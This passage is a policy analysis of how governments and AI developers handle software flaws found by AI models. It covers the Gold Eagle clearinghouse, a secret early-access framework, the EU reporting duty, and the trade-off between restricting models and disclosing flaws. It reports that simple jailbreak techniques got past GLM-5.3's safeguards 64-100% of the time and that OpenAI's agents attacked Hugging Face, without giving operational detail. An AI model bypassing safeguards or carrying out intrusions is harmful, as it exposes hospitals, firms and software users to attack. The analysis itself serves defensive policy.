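Joint selection has some advantages. Officials may know that a small water company serves a military base, or that a hostile state controls an applicant through a subsidiary. They could also push to include organisations with little commercial value to a developer. The order separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But officials could favour domestic firms or political allies, and without published criteria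 a rejected applicant would struggle to show favouritism.

### Gold Eagle

The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. A senior official said that government and industry engineers would rank and fix the flaws, and that models such as Mythos would help find them. The clearinghouse was already accepting reports, but officials were still building a system to share the details without leaks.

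In August, CISA and the Treasury released the software for handling reports. It checks incoming reports and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. If a report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, the software opens a case in VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CISA tells people with traditional vulnerability reports to keep using VINCE directly, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

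Like Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared response team, Gold Eagle should spare manufacturers duplicate reports. If a power company reports a flaw in an industrial controller, the government can also tell other power companies what to do while they wait for a patch. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explained that Gold Eagle only coordinates the work, so the government can't make the manufacturer write the patch.

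Companies also need to trust the government with a list of their weaknesses. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information from some lawsuits and from regulatory enforcement, but it was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. At the launch, the senior official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Wiley's lawyers suggested that contracts might protect participants if the law lapsed.

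The White House (2026) named no companies and gave no figures in its announcement. SC Media reported that Anthropic was expected to take part. In a review published by Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown noted that the government also hadn't explained how it would choose software to test, who would see the findings, or how long they would stay inside the programme. Nor had it specified whether a software company could tell its own customers about a flaw found through Gold Eagle. If it can't, Gold Eagle would bring back the kind of restriction on sharing that Anthropic had just removed from Glasswing.

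In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts said the government's promises about Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. That would be useful to a hospital with two IT staff and hundreds of updates waiting. But the government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has received, passed on or helped to fix, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has sped up patching.

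### The framework for early access

Officials finished the framework by the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August they presented it at the White House to those three companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia and others. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it.

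Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

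The framework leaves out open models, so the government isn't promised an early look at the models that attackers can most easily run without supervision. The loss may be modest as long as open models trail closed ones by several months, because officials will already have examined a closed model with similar abilities.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even reveal that one took place. The clearest evidence that anyone has used the process comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the review "productive". He didn't say whether the review changed the release.

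In December the administration met companies that had signed a separate accord about internal controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the milestones they set concern auditors and board committees, not early access. Officials also repeated their view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The government therefore sometimes tells the public its conclusion about a finding, but the public can't check how it reached that conclusion.

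By early December, the public still lacked these details:

| | Gold Eagle | Early-access framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the government receives | Reports of flaws | Access to an unreleased model |
| Participants | No official list | No official list; OpenAI says it submitted Astra |
| Selection | How it chooses software to scan | The threshold for models and the criteria for partners |
| Other recipients | Who sees unpatched flaws, and for how long | Which partners get early access, and whether foreign governments can |
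| Results | Flaws received, reported and fixed | Findings of any review |

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners or to a yearly count of fixed flaws. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The large companies that saw the framework can prepare for a review, while a smaller rival may not know whether its next model would need one.

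### Agencies that also attack

The NSA protects US government systems, but it also uses software flaws to break into foreign ones. The order involves the agency in both the clearinghouse and the early-access framework. If a power company reports an unpatched flaw to Gold Eagle and the NSA can see it, the agency could use the flaw against a foreign target until the fix arrives, and might prefer the fix to arrive late.

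An exploit held by a government has leaked and caused harm before. The NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue for a flaw in Windows, which it had reportedly kept for years. Someone obtained the exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but in May attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

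Officials with 30 days' early access to a new model could run it over foreign telephone equipment and keep any flaws it found secret. Those flaws would never pass through Gold Eagle, and the developer might never learn of them. Semafor's opinion column *View* described a head start on offensive and defensive cyber work as the framework's real use. The order allows for limits on how the government uses a model, but the administration has not published them.

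The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to keep a software flaw secret or disclose it. The White House published the current rules in November 2017. An agency with a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. Other agencies, including the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the CIA, then state their interest in it. A board of agency representatives weighs how many people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do with it, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence work. The board decides by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote.

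The rules favour disclosure unless an agency can show an overriding reason to keep the flaw secret. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. Every year, it reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. However, agreements with companies or foreign governments can restrict what it discloses, and the public learns almost nothing about individual decisions.

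The protection this offers depends on how the government learned of the flaw. If Anthropic has already told the maintainer, the board can't keep the flaw secret, though an agency might still exploit it before it is patched. If a company tells only Gold Eagle, the company relies on the government to pass on the report. The process matters most when an agency itself finds a flaw with a new model, because then no outsider knows about it.

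Officials have described Gold Eagle as purely defensive. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said the aim was "to relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". But neither the order nor the White House announcement mentions the equities process or rules out agencies using a reported flaw before the vendor fixes it. A published rule that sent every valid report to the vendor within a few days would do more to address the concern about such use than a statement of purpose.

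When the White House published the 2017 rules, its cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, argued that the government needs to keep some flaws to gather intelligence, identify attackers and respond to adversaries. The NSA had said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how dangerous the withheld flaws were, or how long the agency used the others before disclosing them. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had kept in earlier years, but it did not say how many it still held.

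AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret. If other people's models are likely to find the flaw soon, it loses its intelligence value sooner, and keeping it secret leaves the country's own hospitals and banks exposed in the meantime. An agency that can easily find a replacement also gives up less by disclosing. But AI could also lead agencies to keep more flaws, since an agency that finds ten times as many and still discloses 91% of them keeps ten times as many as before.

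### The European duty to report attacks

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A manufacturer here is a company that sells hardware or software in the EU under its own name, wherever it is based. The duty also covers products that were already on sale when it began.

Manufacturers report through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national response team, normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base. The national team passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold, though it can delay this on security grounds.

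The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. Suppose a camera maker learns at 9 a.m. on 22 October that someone has used a flaw to take over a customer's cameras. Its warning is due by 9 a.m. on 23 October and its notification by 9 a.m. on 25 October. If it releases a fix on 30 October, its final report is due by 13 November.

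A model's discovery of a flaw doesn't trigger this deadline. The law counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. When Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, Mozilla was looking for them in its own browser, so no malicious actor was involved. The same applies if a tester builds a working exploit and runs it on an isolated machine. A manufacturer may report such a flaw voluntarily.

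The reporting duty falls on the manufacturer of the affected product, not on whoever found the flaw. If Anthropic saw signs of an attack on another company's database software, the Act would require that company, not Anthropic, to report it once the company had reliable evidence. Volunteers who maintain open-source code without selling it do not count as manufacturers, and foundations that support commercially used projects have a lighter duty.

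The PHP case shows that the boundary can be hard to draw. Amazon's decoy recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, but not a successful attack on a real website. A company that sold a product containing PHP could reasonably have argued that this wasn't yet reliable evidence of exploitation. If an attacker had then taken over a customer's server, the company could no longer have argued this.

Because of the narrow definition, most AI findings don't reach governments. If it had covered every flaw, manufacturers would have had to send European agencies thousands of reports on unpatched software, making those agencies an obvious target. Dozens of security experts objected in a 2023 open letter that even reports of exploited flaws could reach too many governments before a fix existed, and that some governments might use them for surveillance.

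From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including an open-source one, will also have to report it to whoever maintains the component. A model's discovery alone can trigger this duty. If a company in Glasswing used Mythos to find a flaw in a networking library inside its own controllers, it could no longer fix its copy without telling the library's maintainers.

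## Disclosure compared with access-only control

Under access-only control, a developer limits who can use its model but has no duty to report or fix the flaws the model finds. Anthropic and OpenAI both limit access and report flaws, though reporting costs them money and takes up maintainers' time. A developer could drop either measure, so it is useful to know what each would achieve alone.

### Four arrangements

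Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a hospital's mail server software in April, and anyone can download an equally capable model in September.

If the developer restricts the model and keeps the flaw private, attackers can't use the model against the hospital in April, but in September they can find the flaw with a model of their own. The hospital will then have no patch to install. If the developer restricts the model but tells the maintainer about the flaw, as Anthropic does, the hospital may have the patch by September. The hospital still can't use the model to check a booking system that no Glasswing partner has a reason to examine.

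A general release with safeguards lets the hospital do some of that checking, while the developer keeps reporting the flaws its own scans find. Anthropic released Fable 5 on roughly these terms. Attackers can use the model too, so the hospital's safety depends on how well the refusals and filters stop them.

With no safeguards, attackers and defenders gain the same abilities on the same day. The closest example is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and alter them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks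 in its tests.

| Arrangement | Who can attack with the model | Which flaws get fixed | Who stays exposed | Once others have an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, findings private | Selected users, and anyone who steals access | Those in the users' own software | Everyone else | Attackers can look for all the remaining flaws |
| Restricted, with disclosure | Selected users, and anyone who steals access | Those that maintainers have time to fix | People who don't install patches, or whose software nobody scanned | Attackers can use only flaws that are unfixed or unpatched |
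| General release with safeguards and disclosure | Anyone who gets past the safeguards | Those that maintainers have time to fix, from more finders | People who don't install patches | Attackers can switch to a model without safeguards |
| General release without safeguards | Anyone | Those that users choose to report | Anyone slower than the attackers | Little changes |

Developers can combine these arrangements. Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the partners can't have got many fixes released before the weights became public.

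### The case for access limits

Access limits work from the first day. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, only the organisations it had selected could use the model, unless someone stole access. A fix for a software flaw takes longer to work because a maintainer has to write it and every deployer has to install it.

Access limits also help against attacks that need no new flaw. An intruder might sign in with a stolen password, find a badly configured server and move from there to the payroll system. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a privately run model could help with many tasks at once. Help Net Security reports that the models in AISI's Zero Energy test used knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals, and built or repaired their own tools. Denying an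 attacker the model removes its help with every step, while fixing a flaw closes only one route into the network.

Restricting a model also takes none of a maintainer's time. This matters when Anthropic alone is reporting about 21 flaws a day to projects that may have only one or two volunteers.

Limits on model access can help even after a flaw becomes public. An exploit for PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws fixed in October, rarely works on a second target without changes, because memory layout depends on each server's setup. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that leading models adapted the exploit to a new target within hours, while the open models it tested did not. Hacktron, which sells security services, expects the gap to narrow. For now, an attacker who can't use a leading model may compromise fewer servers with the same public flaw.

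Access limits leave every flaw in place, which is their main weakness. They also lose most of their value once attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, and a poorly designed restriction may make that more likely. In June, the US government blocked foreign access to Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended it worldwide. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the opportunity this gave an open-weight rival.

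### How quickly open-weight models catch up

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, with five attempts at each. It then matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had a similar score and counted the months between their releases.

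GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

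AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it came from only a few simulations. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. It warned that the estimate didn't predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump in skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability to be on par with that of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

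Late in July, the two institutes tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it performed significantly worse than the newest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit. The leading US models took complete control in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

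GLM-5.3 arrived a few weeks later and did much better. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic gave it 410 attempts at ExploitBench and it built 50 complete exploits, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Z.ai had planned to release the weights around 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. On this one skill, Mythos Preview's lead lasted about as long as AISI's estimate implied.

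Newer estimates of the lag still disagree. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry estimated six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. Open models seem to catch up sooner at single tasks, such as building an exploit, than at long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

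Open models lag restricted ones by several months, but each new restricted model starts its own lead, so access limits don't all stop working on one date. By December, attackers with open models could do much of what Mythos Preview did in April, but there was no sign that they could match GPT-6.2 Astra.

Open models can also be much cheaper to run, which lets an attacker try more often. At the prices AISI used, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

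### Whether public models find the same flaws

Keeping a flaw private protects users only if other people's models don't find it too. The best test would give a public model code that a restricted model has already searched, without showing it the restricted model's results, and count how many of the same flaws it finds, but most of the evidence is less direct.

Anthropic itself accepted in May that many generally available models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) went further, reporting that researchers could already find many of the flaws that Mythos finds without using such models, though "many" does not specify what share. The article also reported the security company AISLE's claim that its own system was beating Mythos at several tests.

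PHP2Shell is a better-documented case, since Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found the flaws independently. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Calif worked partly with OpenAI's tools, but Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that Wiz used its own models, so at least one team found the flaws without OpenAI's models. Researchers had noticed some of the underlying weaknesses in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. Old, half-understood bugs like these may be the kind that several teams with good models will find at once. All three teams were experts, though, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary criminal with a downloaded model would have found the same flaws.

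*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of an open model, GLM-5.3, on Firefox. Mozilla puts its fixes into public code before it ships them to users, and the researchers gave the model access to those changes. For about $1,000 of computing, the model turned them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a web page.

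The public fixes weren't enough for the whole attack, because the model also had to escape Firefox's sandbox. The Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that the model escaped using an unpublished flaw, which it rediscovered while working on each of six Firefox releases. Another team using the model would therefore probably find the flaw too. But the same approach failed on Chrome after the researchers had spent about $100,000.

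GLM-5.3's results may also overstate its ability to find flaws. Irregular found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined in one test, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. A model that has memorized the repaired version of a program can find the flaw by comparing that version with the unrepaired one, but this doesn't work for flaws nobody has repaired. Memorization can't explain all its results, because Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, wireless and graphics drivers, and network devices.

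Open models can probably already find some of the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding, though nobody has measured what share.

### What a fix protects and whom it exposes

A fix protects the people who install it from every attacker who would have used that flaw, whether the attacker has Mythos, a downloaded model or no AI at all, and whether the attack comes next week or in five years. Early warning can also help before the patch is ready. Cloudflare added protection against PHP2Shell about nine hours before the announcement, including for customers on its free plan.

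Installing the fix takes much longer. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines vulnerable to PHP2Shell fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one vulnerable machine. PHP2Shell made headlines around the world, so owners probably install fixes for less publicised flaws more slowly. Some users had no simple fix to install. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists no official release for PHP 8.1 and older, only source code that users or their Linux distributor could adapt. By 28 October the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws, and their makers had fixed 144.

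Publicity makes the delay more dangerous. Sundararajan describes how an OpenAI post about the PHP flaws spread the news far beyond security specialists while volunteers were still doing much of the repair work. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed updates.

For a deployer that patches slowly, disclosure can therefore increase the risk at first. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a secret flaw, and a hospital takes a month to install patches. If everyone who knows of the flaw stays silent for six months, attackers have about a 26% chance of finding it in that time. If the maintainer releases a patch, attackers can almost certainly work out the flaw from it, and the hospital is exposed for most of the month it takes to install the patch.

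But keeping the flaw secret becomes riskier over time. If better open models raise attackers' monthly chance of finding it to 20%, attackers have a 93% chance of finding it over the following year, and the hospital has no patch. A hospital that installs patches within two days barely faces this trade-off. In either case, attackers who know about a flaw still have to choose that hospital as a target.

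### How many fixes fit into the lead

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. Anthropic's counts allow a rough estimate of how many flaws open-source maintainers can fix in that time. On 2 November, 4,458 of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still open, and maintainers had been releasing about 3.2 patches a day. At that rate, they would release about 400 patches during a four-month lag (122 days) and about 690 during a seven-month lag (213 days).

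| Assumption | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 patches a day, no new reports | About 400 fixed (9%) | About 690 fixed (15%) |
| 32 patches a day, no new reports | About 3,950 fixed (89%) | All fixed, after about 4.5 months |
| 32 patches a day, 21 new reports a day | About 3,100 still open | About 2,100 still open |
| 3.2 patches a day, high and critical flaws first | About 29% of those flaws fixed | About 51% of those flaws fixed |

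A tenfold increase in the patching rate would greatly change the result only if Anthropic stopped sending reports. If it kept reporting at the same pace, maintainers would need about 13 months to clear the backlog. Such an increase is conceivable, since companies using Claude Security patched about 100 flaws a day, but those companies were paying programmers to fix their own code.

Fixing serious flaws first takes much less work. In May, about 30% of the unpatched reports concerned high or critical flaws. If that share still held in November, about 1,350 of the 4,458 were serious, and maintainers could fix between 29% and 51% of them during the lead without working any faster. Attackers may want even fewer. If they would want only 5% of the open flaws, or about 220, maintainers who knew which ones could fix them all in ten weeks. Claude's severity ratings are not good enough to pick out those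 220, so maintainers would also need to know how widely people use the software and whether an attacker can reach the flaw.

Anthropic's actual lead gives a check on these numbers. If reports and patches both came at a steady pace after May, maintainers had fixed about 415 of roughly 3,700 reported flaws (about 11%) by 28 August, when GLM-5.3's weights were due.

These figures leave out the code that companies repaired for themselves. Glasswing did better there, with more than 9,300 patches by October. The figures also leave out the 32,879 candidates that Anthropic had found but not reported by November. Until Anthropic reports them, those candidates are effectively under access-only control. Garrity expected other researchers using AI to find and report many of the same flaws while Anthropic worked through its backlog, and worried that attackers would find some of them first.

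### Attacks since April 2026

Evidence from attacks on real systems should help settle the argument, but investigators seldom know whether an attacker used a model, or which one. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* pointed out in October that more disclosed flaws don't necessarily mean more attacks.

The attacks on Plex, a program for streaming films from a home computer, show how publishing flaws can harm people who haven't updated. Plex released a fix for four flaws in early August, giving users more than two months to update before a researcher published a description of the flaws on 16 October. The next day, a decoy server recorded attackers using them to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Without the fix, even careful users would have been exposed.

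In the worst confirmed PHP2Shell attack, the attacker combined the PHP flaw with one in the Linux kernel to take full control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream Research, which reported the attack, saw signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's machines but had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. Few owners would expect a firewall to run PHP, so they might not realise that a PHP flaw affected them.

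Other attempts failed. One attacker targeted a flaw in Brotli, a widely used format for compressing web traffic. When the security firm ELLIO replayed the attack in its lab, the last stage failed all 50 times. Wiz hadn't seen a complete PHP2Shell attack succeed in its own data, despite the huge number of attempts. This fits Hacktron's result that adapting these exploits is hard without a leading model.

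After a Linux kernel flaw that Anthropic reported became public, the researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers reachable through the affected feature and saw scans that appeared to be looking for the flaw, according to Hackaday. By early November, nobody had seen attackers use it on a large scale.

Some attacks would have succeeded no matter how many flaws maintainers had fixed. Between April and July, attackers altered files on the update servers for the backup program AOMEI Backupper, so customers who updated promptly could receive malware. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. The paper gives few details, and Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber defence. If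 the reports are accurate, access limits in the United States did not stop a well-funded state from obtaining a capable system.

Together, these cases support fast patching more than either secrecy or publicity. They provide little evidence of how much limiting access achieved, because nobody can observe the attacks that criminals would have carried out with Mythos Preview in April if they had had access.

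### The disagreement over open models

Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview should be restricted because defenders needed a head start. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that comparable models "have now arrived". They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do, though they accepted that the model can also help defenders. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August about open-weight models with cyber skills close to those of the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell access to closed models, so they would benefit if governments or customers turned against open ones.

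Z.ai replied that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them, Baptista and Chen reported. Independent researchers made much the same complaint about Glasswing. Their argument is supported by Hugging Face's use of open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, as reported by The Decoder.

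The usual answer to Z.ai is that a developer can't take back an open release. Z.ai can't stop someone from misusing a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own computer, whereas Anthropic can close an abusive customer's account. A small security team would also need to find and fix flaws in its software faster than attackers with the same model could exploit them, and most small teams have other work to do.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and supports them, argued in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible harm. Others had predicted much worse, including the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

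In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after the October flaws, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" understated the disruption for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also noted that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, since someone with the Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit the page.

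Lambert is right that the most alarming predictions haven't come true so far, but the months after August are a poor test of what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws in Firefox, and Glasswing's partners had spent more than four months repairing their products. An open release in April would have given attackers the model before any of that work. Careful intrusions can also take longer than a month or two to notice.

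Access-only control would help maintainers less than their complaints about workload might suggest. They would no longer receive Anthropic's reports, but they would still receive reports from everyone else using public models. They would also have to fix the same flaws later, with less of a lead over attackers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, but they did not ask it to stop. The mistaken reports that Stenberg received about curl are a better reason to check reports before sending them than to withhold them.

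### When each measure adds protection

Access limits give the most added protection in the months after a model gains an ability that no open model has, provided the developer prevents theft. The limits on Mythos Preview gave this protection in April. By December, withholding its ordinary bug-finding from the public achieved much less, because attackers could download the open model GLM-5.3. Limits on a newer model can still deny attackers help with steps that open models handle badly, such as adapting a difficult exploit or running a long attack.

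Safeguards on a public model protect people less when attackers can get the same help from another model. Anthropic's researchers found that simple techniques for bypassing safeguards worked on GLM-5.3 but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Claude's safeguards therefore protect people from attacks that Claude would refuse to help with and GLM-5.3 can't carry out. For tasks GLM-5.3 does well, an attacker can use it instead, and Claude's refusals mostly inconvenience defenders who have chosen Claude.

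Disclosure helps when someone can write a fix and deployers can install it before attackers use the flaw. Firefox is close to ideal because it updates itself, though Mozilla could make the browser safer by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it. Old cameras that contain the FatFs library are a bad case because their manufacturers may never issue an update. Publishing the details would help owners who can disconnect the cameras, but it would also help attackers find the ones that stay online.

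Keeping a finding private for longer can make sense when a fix needs changes across a whole industry and nobody else is likely to find the flaw soon. The finder still has to tell the people who can make those changes, because defenders can't use the delay to prepare for a flaw they don't know about.
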